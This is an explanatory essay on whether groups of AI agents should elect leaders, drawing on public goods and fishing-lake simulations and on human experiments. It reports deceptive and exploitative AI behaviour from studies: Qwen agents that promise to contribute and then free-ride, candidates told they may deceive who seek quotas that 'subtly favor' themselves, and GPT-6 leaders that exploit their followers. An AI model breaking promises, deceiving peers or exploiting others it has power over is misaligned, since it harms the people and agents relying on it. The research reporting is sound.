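# Should groups of AI agents elect leaders with authority? Benefits and risks

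## Free-riding, authority and elections in groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have tools to search the web, run code or send messages. A group of agents is several such programs that share a task or a resource. They may be copies of a single model or come from different companies.

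OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that ran at the same time and found a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The work on that problem took about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages between agents. OpenAI's researchers directed much of the work by choosing the problems, giving different groups different versions of the question, moving agents from one problem to another and carrying useful findings between groups.

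Those agents all worked for one company towards one result, so they mostly needed coordination, meaning a way to split up the work and avoid doing the same job twice. The usual tools for this are simple. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of Anthropic's coding tool, describes a shared task list, a mailbox for each agent and a file lock that stops two agents from claiming the same task.

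When agents' interests differ, the group needs some enforcement as well as coordination. Suppose four firms each send an agent to help run a shared database, and each firm tells its agent to keep the firm's own costs down. The firm is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for. Each agent does best for its principal if the other three handle the upkeep. Even if all four agree on a plan, any of them can still leave its share undone.

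### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with an experiment called the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing.

An agent free-rides when it benefits from what the group provides while contributing less than its share. For example, four agents might each have 20 tokens and the option to contribute them to a pot that is doubled and split equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each agent ends with 40. If nobody contributes, each still has 20. If one agent keeps its tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the pot of 60 becomes 120 and each agent receives 30. The free-rider ends with 50 and the others with 30 each.

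One agent's final holding, then, depends on its own choice and on the other three as follows.

| | It contributes 20 | It keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three contribute | 40 | 50 |
| The other three keep their tokens | 10 | 20 |

In either row, an agent that keeps its tokens ends with 10 more than if it contributes them, but if all four agents keep theirs for this reason, each ends with 20 instead of 40. In general, an agent that starts with *e* tokens and contributes *c* ends with *e* − *c* + *mT*/*N*, where *T* is the group's total contribution, *m* the multiplier and *N* the number of members. For each token an agent contributes, it gets back only *m*/*N*, here half a token, while the group as a whole gets back *m*, here two. The dilemma exists whenever *m* is greater than 1 and *m*/*N* is less than 1.

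Whether AI agents free-ride in practice depends heavily on the model. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five copies of the same model play the game for 20 rounds, with a multiplier of 1.6 and, at first, no leader and no messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed every time, but each agent gave only 10 of its 20 tokens on average. GPT-4o contributed almost every time, Grok 3 in 16% of its decisions, and Qwen Plus never. In a further comparison, public messages raised the share of decisions with any contribution from 59% to 92%, averaged over six models, and raised the Claude agents' contributions to the full 20 tokens. Qwen remained the exception, often promising to contribute and then not doing so.

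Unlike talk, a fine can remove the incentive to free-ride. Free-riding gains an agent 10 tokens in the four-agent game, so any fine above 10 is enough if it is certain to be imposed. In the game that Seyedin and colleagues designed, a manager can spend one token to take three from another agent. At that rate, a 12-token fine costs the punisher 4 tokens. The whole group benefits if the free-rider starts to contribute, but only the punisher bears the cost, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to another. This is another form of free-riding. Giving one agent the job of punishing is one way to solve it, and a reason to have a leader.

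### The shared lake

The second standard problem is the common-pool resource, a shared stock such as a fishery or forest that regrows but collapses if members take too much. Free-riders overharvest the stock, and the damage lasts. In the version of the game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), one round in which everyone overharvests a full stock permanently destroys it.

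*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language-model agents on this problem. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, the program reveals who took what, and the agents discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below five tons, fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

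The sustainable catch for five agents is 10 tons each per month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month it is empty.

Most models of the time failed, usually in the first month. Piatti and colleagues also ran two other versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. Across all three settings, the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs (8 of 15), and Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did. Discussion cut overuse by 21%, and prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same also helped.

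In one GovSim variation, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the older agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. When persuasion failed, they had no other means of enforcement, because GovSim doesn't let agents fine or exclude each other.

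These scores are now out of date. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing runs, three per set-up, and again found that large models could sustain the fish stock while small ones failed without the "what if everybody did this" prompt. In a newer shared-pool game, from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), five of six models preserved the stock in every run as long as all agents had equal power. That game is more forgiving than GovSim because agents also earn from what they leave in the pool, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

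The problem will not necessarily disappear as models improve. *Draining the Energy Commons* reviews experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

A model that can calculate the sustainable catch can also calculate how much it would gain by exceeding it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from this literature that what happens to a shared resource depends on how the interaction is set up. Giving one agent authority is one way to change that setup.

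### What a leader may control

Authority is a recognised power to decide for others. It comes in several kinds, and a leader with one kind may lack the rest.

The mildest form of authority is the power to propose a policy. If agents fish a shared lake, their leader might announce a limit of 10 tons, but each agent would still choose its own catch. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gave elected leaders roughly this power.

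A leader that decides everyone's contribution has far more power. In the four-agent game, it could order every member to contribute 20 tokens, which would end free-riding immediately. It could also order the other three to contribute 20 each, contribute nothing itself, and finish with 50. That would be self-dealing, the use of authority for private gain at the group's expense.

The power to punish leaves members free to choose but changes the payoffs of their choices. In the game by Seyedin and colleagues, the manager has 10 tokens a round for punishments and another 10 for rewards, and each token it spends lowers or raises another agent's payoff by three. The rules don't limit fines to free-riders, so a manager could also fine an agent that voted for a rival.

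A leader may also have special rights over the pool. In one version of Borah's game, a "king" moves last and may take everything the others leave in it.

A leader's control over information is a form of power that is easy to overlook because it moves no tokens. In the game by Seyedin and colleagues, only the manager sees what each agent contributed. The workers see just the total, so they cannot easily check whether a fine was fair. This also weakens elections, because voters who depend on the leader's figures have little else to judge the leader's record by.

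### Ways of choosing a leader

Most simulations with elections use plurality voting, in which each agent casts one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins, even with less than half. In the game by Seyedin and colleagues, agents hold an election every five rounds. The sitting manager defends its record, and all candidates make speeches and may send private offers to individual voters. The manager may run for re-election and vote for itself. Ties are broken at random.

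With appointment, someone outside the group, such as the engineer who builds the system or the customer who uses it, picks the leader. With choice by lot, the leader is a random member. A random leader is a useful comparison in experiments because it can have the same powers as an elected leader without having won a vote.

An election can affect a group in three ways. It may put a different kind of agent in charge (selection). The prospect of removal or re-election may change how the leader behaves (accountability). Members may also accept decisions more readily because they accept the leader's right to make them, whether or not they fear punishment (legitimacy). An experiment that only compares groups with an elected leader to groups without a leader cannot separate these effects from the effect of having a leader at all.

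Computer scientists also use the phrase "leader election" for the way machines that keep copies of the same database choose one of them to decide the order of changes. If that machine crashes, the others need a replacement quickly. In Raft, a widely used protocol for this, a machine that has received no message from the leader for a short, random time requests votes from the others. Each machine votes for the first candidate to request its vote whose records are at least as up to date as its own, and a majority wins. Raft doesn't assess whether a candidate would be fair or competent, and doesn't need to, because every machine runs the same rules and has no interests of its own.

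### Do any working systems elect leaders?

Products in which agents elect a leader with power over the rest are hard to find. In Claude Code teams, an experimental feature from Anthropic, the main session is the lead by design. It creates its teammates and can assign them tasks. OpenAI's account of its 10,000 agents mentions no election.

There are a few minor exceptions. In Agentromatic, a developer's demonstration, agents bid for a task, argue over it and vote for a leader for that task alone, but there is no evidence of real use. The AI Village, a live experiment in which models from several companies work together, is a better example. AI Digest reports that its agents had to elect a leader to choose the week's goal. GPT-5 planned an elaborate ballot but never published the form, so the agents voted in the chat, where each could approve several candidates. Three models tied with nine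 approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then won a runoff by seven votes to one and chose to build an interactive fiction game.

That episode shows that current agents can hold an election, if somewhat chaotically. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether having a leader helped the group. The evidence on that question comes from simulations and from older experiments with people.

One view is that agents should elect leaders, because a group with a leader cooperates better and voters can choose a cooperative leader and replace a bad one. A second is that groups should avoid concentrating authority, because an agent with power over the others can exploit them or ruin the shared resource, however it gained that power. A third is that agents should vote on rules that bind every member equally and leave little to any one agent's discretion, such as a catch limit or a fixed fine. A fourth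 is that people should appoint the leaders and keep the power to remove them, because agents act on people's behalf and should answer to them.

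## The case for electing leaders

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who cannot rely on each other's promises should hand power to an authority strong enough to enforce them. In a public goods game, such an authority would be a leader who sets everyone's contribution, so only the leader could free-ride.

Supporters of elected leadership want a leader with authority, as Hobbes did, but they would make that authority temporary by holding regular elections. Group members usually know something about how the others have behaved, so they can elect one who has contributed. If that leader exploits them, they can elect another. Some supporters also expect an elected leader to have more legitimacy.

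In the example of four firms with a shared database, the agents would elect one of themselves to assign the upkeep. The winner might give most of the work to the other three. Supporters of elections accept that risk because a neglected database would be worse for everyone, and because the other three could vote for a different agent next time.

The case for electing leaders combines two claims: authority increases cooperation, and elections give that authority to good leaders. There is direct evidence from AI agents for the first claim. Seyedin and colleagues found that Grok agents, which rarely contributed without a leader, contributed every time once a manager could punish them. But their experiments introduced managers before elections, so this increase shows the effect of having a manager who can punish, not of electing one.

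### An elected allocator in a human experiment

*An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (Hamman, Weber and Woon, 2011) tested both claims on people, mostly students in Pittsburgh. Each group had nine members, and each member received 100 tokens a round. Every token put in the common pot paid 0.15 tokens to each member, or 1.35 in all. Contributing a token therefore cost its owner 0.85 tokens, which gave members a strong incentive to free-ride.

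In some groups, members elected an "allocator" at the start of every round. The allocator set a separate contribution for each member, and nobody could refuse or appeal. This is close to the most power a leader could have over contributions.

| Outcome | Tokens per member | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 100 each | 900 |
| Everyone contributes 100 | 135 each | 1,215 |
| A selfish allocator makes the other eight contribute | 220 for the allocator, 120 for the others | 1,180 |
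| A majority of five makes the other four contribute | 160 for the majority, 60 for the minority | 1,040 |

With a selfish allocator, the pot holds 800 tokens and each member receives 120. The allocator also keeps its own 100. With a ruling majority, the pot holds 400 tokens and each member receives 60. The five members of the majority also keep their own 100 each, so they end with 160 each, while the four in the minority end with 60 each.

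Even a selfish allocator leaves the others with 120 tokens, 20 more than they would have if nobody contributed. In this game, Hobbes's argument therefore holds for a bad ruler as well as a good one, but only because the allocator's power is limited to setting contributions. A leader who controlled how the pot was paid out could leave the others with nothing.

In majority tyranny, a bare majority uses the leader's power to make the minority pay for everyone. The minority would be better off with no leader, while each member of the majority earns 25 tokens more than under full contribution and so has no financial reason to stop.

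#### What the groups did

The experiment had 216 participants in 24 groups. All the groups first played five rounds without a leader, and average contributions fell from around 45% of the tokens to around 15%. The groups then played at least 15 more rounds under different conditions. Four groups continued as before, four could chat for up to 90 seconds before each round, eight elected allocators without a chat, and eight had both the chat and elected allocators.

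The groups that carried on as before were contributing about 1% by round 20. Chat raised contributions sharply at first, but they had fallen to about 13% by round 20. In the groups with elected allocators, average contributions stayed above 85% throughout, with or without chat. Allocators imposed full contribution on everyone, including themselves, in 72.8% of their decisions. They made everyone but themselves contribute in 6.9% and favoured a majority of five in 3.4%.

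Most people with nearly unlimited power over the group's contributions used it fairly, although allocating selfishly could have earned them an extra 85 tokens in a single round. Still, allocators made the selfish choice at least once in 10 of the 16 groups with elections, and in five of those 10 it happened only once.

#### How much did voting add?

Hamman and colleagues credit the result mainly to selection. Before each vote, members saw each person's average contribution in the first five rounds. During those rounds, members hadn't known that elections were coming, so they had no reason to contribute just to impress voters. In the first election, 42% of participants voted for themselves. Of the rest, 48% voted for the group's highest contributor and 12% for the lowest. The highest contributor won in 10 of the 16 groups.

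Past contributions helped predict how people would lead. Allocators who had been the highest contributors in their group set average contributions of 96.8%, compared with 94.8% for those in the middle and 69.8% for the lowest contributors. The lowest contributors also made selfish decisions far more often, in 23.8% of cases, and favoured a majority in another 16.7%. The two groups with the worst records had both elected their lowest contributor, possibly because that person's name came first on the ballot.

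These figures also suggest that choosing leaders at random might have worked nearly as well. In a group of nine, a lottery would pick the highest contributor one time in nine, the lowest one time in nine, and someone in the middle otherwise. If each kind of allocator behaved as it did in the experiment, contributions would average about 92%, roughly the same as under the elected allocators. Voters chose the highest contributors for nearly half of the rounds, but their results were only slightly better than the middle group's. The lowest contributors, whose results were the worst, held power in 13% of rounds, compared with 11% under a lottery.

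This calculation is rough because some groups may have had ties for highest or lowest, and the middle-ranked people who stayed in office may have been better than the average middle-ranked person. A leader picked by lot also wouldn't have to think about re-election. The experiment shows that an authority with binding power can nearly eliminate free-riding, but it had no groups with random leaders, so it doesn't show how much of that effect depends on the vote.

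Voters rewarded and punished their leaders. Allocators who made everyone contribute fully won the next election 93.3% of the time, compared with 60% for those who favoured a majority and 30% for those who made everyone but themselves contribute. Regular elections therefore removed most selfish leaders quickly.

The prospect of losing office was a weak deterrent, though, because the office carried no salary. An allocator who took 220 tokens and then lost the vote to a fair successor would earn 135 in the next round, the same as a fair allocator who stayed in power. A dismissed allocator was worse off only if the successor retaliated or if the allocator had hoped to exploit the group again. Hamman and colleagues likewise conclude that the prospect of future elections did not stop low contributors from making selfish decisions.

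#### A majority that exploited the minority

Elections can go wrong, as they did in one group that could chat before voting. The group started at or near full contribution. Then its allocator, the group's lowest contributor, proposed that five members contribute nothing while the other four contribute 100 each. The allocator explained the advantage: "I would always be leader because the vote is 5–4." Four others agreed, and the group switched to this arrangement in round 12.

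The coalition broke down for a while when the allocator, angry that a member had voted for someone else, forced that member to contribute. The coalition still became the group's most common outcome, occurring in 42.1% of its rounds with elections.

Elections can correct a selfish leader but not this kind of exploitation, because here the leader is doing what most voters want. In the database example, three agents could serve their own firms well by continuing to elect a leader that gives all the upkeep to the fourth.

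Majority tyranny was nevertheless rare in this experiment. It was much more common in earlier ones, cited by Hamman and colleagues, in which groups voted directly on how to divide things up. In one of them, 42% of the proposals that passed favoured a bare majority, and in experiments on bargaining in legislatures the share was often 60–70%. The comparison is loose because the games differed, but supporters of elections can cite it against the claim that voting on decisions instead of leaders would remove the problem.

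#### When members can refuse

In the main experiment, nobody could opt out of the allocator's authority. In a second experiment, every member chose before each round whether to join the part of the group that elected an allocator or to keep control of their own tokens. Those who stayed out still received their share of the pot.

This recreates the original free-rider problem in the decision to join, because each member would like the others to submit to a leader while it stays free. If eight members join and their allocator makes them all contribute fully, the ninth can keep 100 tokens and still collect 120 from the pot.

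Without a chat, few people joined the allocator, and groups contributed only 11.4% of their tokens. With a chat, they contributed 60%, and three of the six groups sustained full contribution in most rounds. The successful groups agreed that the allocator would make everyone contribute fully if everyone joined, but would set contributions to zero for those who had joined if anyone stayed out. In one group where only five had joined, the allocator told the others, "I had to choose 0 for all of us."

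Whether AI agents will agree to obey an elected leader matters most when nobody can impose the rules. A company that runs every agent in a group can build in an elected leader. Agents that belong to four companies would first have to agree to obey one, and each company might prefer that the other companies' agents obey the leader while its own do not.

#### A leader who can only divide the pot

A leader's powers also affect what an election can achieve. *A Simple Twist of Fate*, a later experiment by Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri, used groups of four in which members chose how much to contribute. The leader had to contribute everything and could then divide the doubled pot freely. Some groups elected a leader every four rounds. Others had a permanent leader, a new random leader every four rounds, or a vote on whether to replace the current leader with a random member.

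Contributions were about the same in all four conditions, so voting did not reduce free-riding. Voting did affect how leaders shared the pot. Members were better off with elected leaders than with a permanent one, but no better off than with leaders who changed at random. Members who voted on whether to keep or dismiss their leader were better off than those in either condition without voting.

Contributions in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues were thus probably high because the allocator could set them. An elected leader without that power may still distribute the benefits more fairly, but it cannot be expected to make members contribute.

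### AgentElect: elections among language-model agents

Faulkner and colleagues had AI agents elect leaders in a simulation called AgentElect. It uses the 100-ton lake from GovSim, which had no leaders. After each month's catch, AgentElect multiplies the remaining fish stock by a random factor between 1 and 3, whereas GovSim always doubles it. Runs lasted up to six months, and most had eight agents.

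In groups with elections, four of the agents are candidates and the rest are voters. Each month goes as follows.

1. **Policy.** Each candidate writes an agenda that sets out its principles, how it would divide the catch and how it would enforce the limits.
2. **Election.** The voters read the agendas in random order and choose a leader by plurality vote.
3. **Harvest.** All the agents, including the losing candidates, privately decide how much to catch. Their instructions include the winner's agenda, but they are free to ignore it.
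4. **Leader's report.** The leader sees the true catches and reports them to the group. At this stage nobody else can check the figures.
5. **Discussion.** The leader opens a group conversation about the results. Afterwards, the agents note lessons for the next month.

The candidates differed in their social value orientation, which measures how someone weighs their own gain against the gains of others. Psychologists express it as an angle. At 0 degrees an agent cares only about itself, at 45 degrees it gives itself and others equal weight, and at 90 degrees it cares only about others. Below zero, it wants others to do badly. Faulkner and colleagues gave each candidate an angle and one of four labels, from altruistic (above about 57 degrees) through prosocial and individualistic to competitive (below about −12 degrees). Ordinary voters had no such instructions.

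There were three sets of candidates. The balanced set had one of each type. The altruistic-leaning set had one altruistic, two prosocial and one individualistic candidate, and the competitive-leaning set had one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate. For comparison, some groups had a fixed leader of one type for the whole run, and others had no leader.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all several generations old by late 2026. Half of the runs used a "truthful" prompt that asked agents to be honest and explain their reasoning, and the rest used a "deceptive" prompt that allowed them to conceal their reasoning and manipulate public information. Each combination had ten runs, and GPT-4.1 also played in groups of 20, for a total of 640.

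#### The main results

Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish over the whole run (the measure of social welfare) than groups without leaders, and their fish stocks lasted 128.6% longer. A group that takes everything in the first month catches only 100 tons, so the gain comes from leaving enough fish to replenish the stock. Groups with elected leaders also caught 16.7% more than groups with fixed leaders, and their stocks lasted 35.5% longer.

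The size of the benefit depends on how one averages the results across the eight combinations of model, group size and prompt. On average, groups with elected leaders caught about 43% more than leaderless ones, and their average survival time was about 58% longer. Averaging the percentage gain in survival from each combination instead gives about 122%. Two combinations raise that figure because 20-agent groups without a leader always emptied the lake in the first month, so lasting even one more month counts as a 100% gain.

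Results also differed widely between models. Leaderless Gemini agents with the truthful prompt already kept the lake alive for 5.9 of the six months, so elections could hardly improve on that, but the total catch was 213 tons with elected leaders and only 114 without. For GPT-4.1 with the deceptive prompt, the lake lasted about as long with an elected leader (3.3 months) as without one (3.4 months).

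#### Who won the votes

Voters strongly preferred candidates who cared about the group. With the balanced set and eight agents, the altruistic and prosocial candidates together took three to four of the four votes each month, while the competitive candidate often got none. The groups' vote shares also had a correlation of about 0.85 with the survival of the lake.

Voting differed somewhat between models. GPT-4o agents often chose the altruist. GPT-4.1 agents favoured prosocial candidates early in the run and were more likely to elect altruists later. Gemini agents sometimes gave individualistic candidates substantial support, particularly with the deceptive prompt.

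In one sample election, three voters chose the altruistic candidate and one chose the prosocial candidate. All four rejected the other two candidates for emphasizing personal gain.

However, the selfish candidates in the sample agendas openly say that they are selfish, which made the voters' job easy. One competitive candidate writes that it will allocate a significant portion of the quota to itself. An individualistic candidate that was allowed to deceive still tells voters that it wants a quota system that "appears fair but subtly favors me". These elections are therefore a poor test of whether voters could spot a selfish candidate that pretended to be fair.

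A selfish candidate could lose the vote and still push for a higher catch limit. Faulkner and colleagues measured influence by counting how often agents referred to each other or invited each other to speak. In balanced groups, this count did not differ significantly between competitive and prosocial candidates. In competitive-leaning groups, the individualistic candidates were more influential than the prosocial one on a measure that gives extra weight to attention from influential agents.

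#### The unequal catch

Catches were less equal in groups with elected leaders. On a scale where 1 means everyone catches the same amount, GPT-4o groups with elected leaders scored 0.79 under the truthful prompt, compared with 0.97 for groups with a fixed prosocial leader. In the balanced groups, the competitive candidate caught about 11.5 tons a month, while the altruistic and prosocial candidates each caught about 4.7.

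Voting may not have caused the inequality. Every balanced group included a competitive candidate that kept fishing whether or not it won, while groups with a fixed prosocial leader had no such agent. The inequality does show that elections are a limited remedy, since a greedy agent took a large share even when it lost.

### Would an appointed leader do better?

An election is worth holding only if it works better than simpler ways of choosing a leader. The results for GPT-4o with eight agents and the truthful prompt allow a direct comparison.

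| Type of group | Average total catch (tons) |
|---|---|
| Fixed prosocial leader | 220.62 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 181.90 |
| Elected leader, all three sets of candidates | 178.55 |
| Fixed leader, average of the four types | 167.20 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 165.10 |
| No leader | 118.09 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101.20 |

An appointer who didn't know the leaders' types would do as well as the average fixed leader, 167.20 tons. Elections beat that by about 11 tons. But the average fixed leader beat the leaderless groups by 49 tons, so about four-fifths of the improvement came with having any leader at all. Across all eight combinations of model, group size and prompt, the proportion is closer to three-fifths.

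An appointer who knew enough to choose a prosocial leader would do much better than an election, but a badly informed or careless one might choose a competitive leader, which was worse than having no leader. Elections are valuable in this setting partly because they help avoid that outcome. Even when the candidates leaned competitive, groups that elected their leaders caught 170.70 tons.

Suppose that only prosocial and competitive leaders were available and that an appointer picked a prosocial one with probability *p*. The expected catch would be 220.62*p* + 101.20(1 − *p*), which exceeds the elected groups' 178.55 when *p* is above about 0.65. Appointment would therefore produce a larger expected catch than election if the appointer picked a prosocial leader more than about 65% of the time. This threshold rises to about 67% if the appointer can only tell leaders who care about the group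 (altruistic or prosocial) from those who don't.

For most of the other combinations, the appointer would need to be more reliable. The next table repeats the calculation with a choice between a prosocial and a competitive leader.

| Model, number of agents and prompt | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader | Fixed competitive leader | Accuracy at which appointment draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
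| GPT-4o, 8, truthful | 118.09 | 178.55 | 220.62 | 101.20 | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 117.50 | 167.53 | 197.01 | 100.00 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1, 8, truthful | 152.80 | 178.12 | 173.10 | 100.00 | never |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 127.00 | 133.15 | 165.70 | 100.00 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, truthful | 114.23 | 213.14 | 224.40 | 100.00 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 128.90 | 205.93 | 211.30 | 100.00 | 95% |
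| GPT-4.1, 20, truthful | 100.00 | 161.38 | 172.90 | 105.40 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 100.00 | 134.39 | 135.00 | 100.00 | 98% |

These thresholds are imprecise because each fixed-leader figure is an average of only ten runs, but the broad pattern still favours elections. In five of the eight combinations, an appointer would have to be right more than 80% of the time to beat elections, or could not beat them at all. A competitive leader almost always emptied the lake in the first month, so a single bad appointment was very damaging.

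The calculation also overstates the advantage of elections, because it treats a bad appointment as permanent while an elected leader faces a new vote every month. Someone who could dismiss an appointed leader after one bad month would need less foresight when choosing one, unless the lake had already collapsed by then.

Groups can also choose a leader from volunteers. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested this with 30 agents running on the small GPT-6 Luna model. Agents could join a leader to share costs, and the leader could exploit its followers for private gain. If several agents volunteered, the leader was drawn at random. Luna volunteered in 97% of cases, and the larger GPT-6 Sol, when given the same decisions, in 99%. But Sol began new exploitation in 42% of the cases where it could, and Luna in 32%, so willingness to lead revealed little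 about how a leader would behave.

Followers in that simulation could leave but not vote their leader out, and leaders captured nearly all of the gains from sharing costs. Supporters of elections can reasonably argue that a group needs some way to screen volunteers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not include elections, so we don't know whether voting would have screened them.

### When elections helped less

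A group can only elect one of the available candidates. With GPT-4o, the deceptive prompt and the competitive-leaning set of candidates, elected groups caught 121.85 tons, barely more than the 117.50 tons caught by leaderless groups. Their lakes lasted 1.8 months on average, compared with 1.9 months for leaderless groups. With the truthful prompt and the same candidates, elected groups caught 170.70 tons.

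One candidate was prosocial, so voters had a reasonable option every month. But the individualistic candidates each caught about 15 tons a month and the competitive one about 24, far more than the roughly 6 tons per agent that a full lake could sustain in an average month. With three of the eight agents catching that much, it may not have mattered much who won.

One result from the groups of 20 doesn't fit this explanation. With GPT-4.1 and the truthful prompt, the competitive-leaning groups did best. They caught 207.13 tons, and their lake survived in every run. The balanced groups caught 159.92 tons, and the altruistic-leaning groups caught 117.10 tons.

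One possible reason is that altruistic leaders can be too cautious. In eight-agent GPT-4.1 groups with the deceptive prompt, a fixed altruistic leader kept the lake from running out of fish for all six months in every run, but the group caught only 102.90 tons, about as much as it could have caught by emptying the lake on the first day. Faulkner and colleagues also mention an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic characters made better leaders, perhaps because they were better at pressing others to contribute. If that is right, voters who always choose the most altruistic candidate will sometimes choose a worse leader.

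A more basic problem is that the groups with elections had different kinds of members from the leaderless groups. The leaderless groups consisted entirely of ordinary agents, while half the members of the eight-agent groups with elections were candidates with special personalities, some of them instructed to put others first. In the altruistic-leaning GPT-4o groups with the truthful prompt, the four candidates caught only about 4 tons each per month on average. Such agents might have saved the lake without an election.

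The competitive candidates had the opposite effect, so the mix of personalities could have made elections look better or worse than they are. A fair test would use the same eight agents in every group and change only whether they have a leader and how the leader is chosen (by vote, by lot or by appointment). The 55.4% gain measures the combined effect of the vote, the leader's agenda and the different mix of agents.

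The leaders in AgentElect also had much less power than the allocators in the human experiment. They promised fines, suspensions and reduced quotas in their agendas, but had no way to impose any of these in the simulation. In one discussion, an altruistic leader proposed a limit of 4.1 tons per agent, two selfish candidates pushed for 6, and the group ended up at 5.5.

In another run, the prosocial leader asked an individualistic agent called Jack why it had caught 10 tons. Jack replied that it would keep looking after its own interests "as long as the rules are loose", and asked for enforceable quotas with real consequences. A leader with the power to fine Jack could have met that request.

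## The case against giving one agent authority

A leader with the power to fine Jack could also fine the agents that complained about Jack, or ignore the overfishing and take the largest catch itself. The English historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Opponents of concentrated authority think the risk of such abuse outweighs the benefits of leadership, no matter how the leader came to power.

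Authority gives an agent more to gain from cheating. In a fishing group, a leader who controls the whole catch can gain far more than the few extra tons available to an ordinary member. An agent that behaved well as an equal may therefore behave badly once it is in charge.

Authority also makes mistakes more damaging. In the 100-ton lake, five agents can safely catch 10 tons each. If one of them takes 20, the group leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80, and everyone can then fish a little less until the stock recovers. If a leader who sets all the catches chooses 20 tons each, the lake is empty within the month, even if the other four agents are careful and honest. The risk adds up over time, so a leader with a 2% chance of making a ruinous decision each month has about a 22% chance of making at least one in a year.

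The harm can begin even before the leader acts, because members who expect a leader to take whatever they leave have a reason to take as much as they can first.

This objection is weak when a leader can only suggest a catch limit, and it becomes stronger the more a leader can take or destroy without anyone else's consent.

### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings* (2011), Cox, Ostrom and Walker tested how people use this kind of power. Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities often manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems well without a central ruler.

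The experiment involved 280 students at two American universities, in 70 anonymous groups of four. Each group played once. In the common-pool version, a group started with $120, and members decided how much to take out. Members kept $1 of every $3 they took, and the group shared the money left in the pool equally. A member who took *z* dollars earned *z*/3 + *R*/4, where *R* was the amount left in the pool.

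Taking $3 earned a member $1 but reduced that member's share of the pool by 75 cents, for a net gain of 25 cents. The other three members each lost 75 cents. Each member earned $30 if nobody took anything and $10 if all four took the usual maximum of $30.

In some groups, all four members had equal power and chose at the same time. In others, one member moved last, after seeing what the other three had taken. This member was either a "boss", who had the same $30 limit as the others (the "workers"), or a "king", who could take everything the other three (the "peasants") had left behind.

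Groups with bosses left slightly less in the common pool than groups with equal power, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Groups with kings left significantly less than either.

On average, each peasant took about $17, which left about $70 for the king to choose from. Kings took about $48 of it. Under the payoff rule, the average king earned about $22 and each peasant about $11. Kings earned twice as much as their peasants, but less than the $30 each player would have earned if everyone had left the pool alone. The group earned about $55 in total, not far above the $40 minimum and less than half of the $120 maximum.

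Part of the loss came from the peasants, who left significantly less in the pool than members of equal groups did. Their caution was understandable because, across the bosses and kings, the amount the others left did not significantly affect how the last mover behaved.

A second version of the experiment had the same possible payoffs, but members started with their own money and could contribute it to a public good. A king could take other people's contributions. Peasants contributed about as much as peasants in the first version had left in the common pool. But kings took an average of only 63 cents from the contributions, whereas kings in the common-pool version took about $18 more than the $30 limit for ordinary members. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. Contributing looks generous, whereas peasants who share a common pool have usually taken some of it before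 the king moves. The same formal power can therefore lead to very different amounts of self-dealing.

These kings had no later rounds to consider, since the game ended after their decision. But *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2022) found that unequal power reduced cooperation even when people played repeatedly, especially when the group started with a common pool.

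### The same game with language models

Borah adapted the common-pool version for language models in a simulation called SovSim. Each group has four copies of one model, and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. With a boss or king, each round goes as follows.

1. **First moves.** The three ordinary agents each take between $0 and $30 from the $120 pool, without seeing each other's choices.
2. **The leader's move.** The boss or king sees what they took. A boss may then take up to $30, and a king may take everything left.
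3. **Payment.** Every agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains, as in the human experiment.
4. **Regrowth.** The remaining money doubles, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good.

A full pool therefore recovers completely as long as the group takes no more than $60, or $15 each.

In another version, the king also tells the peasants the size of the pool before they choose, and may lie about it. In the comparison groups, all four agents have equal power and move at the same time.

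#### What a far-sighted king would do

Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 leaves $60 in the pool and earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20. The pool then grows back to $120. A king who takes all $75 earns 75/3 = $25 but empties the pool.

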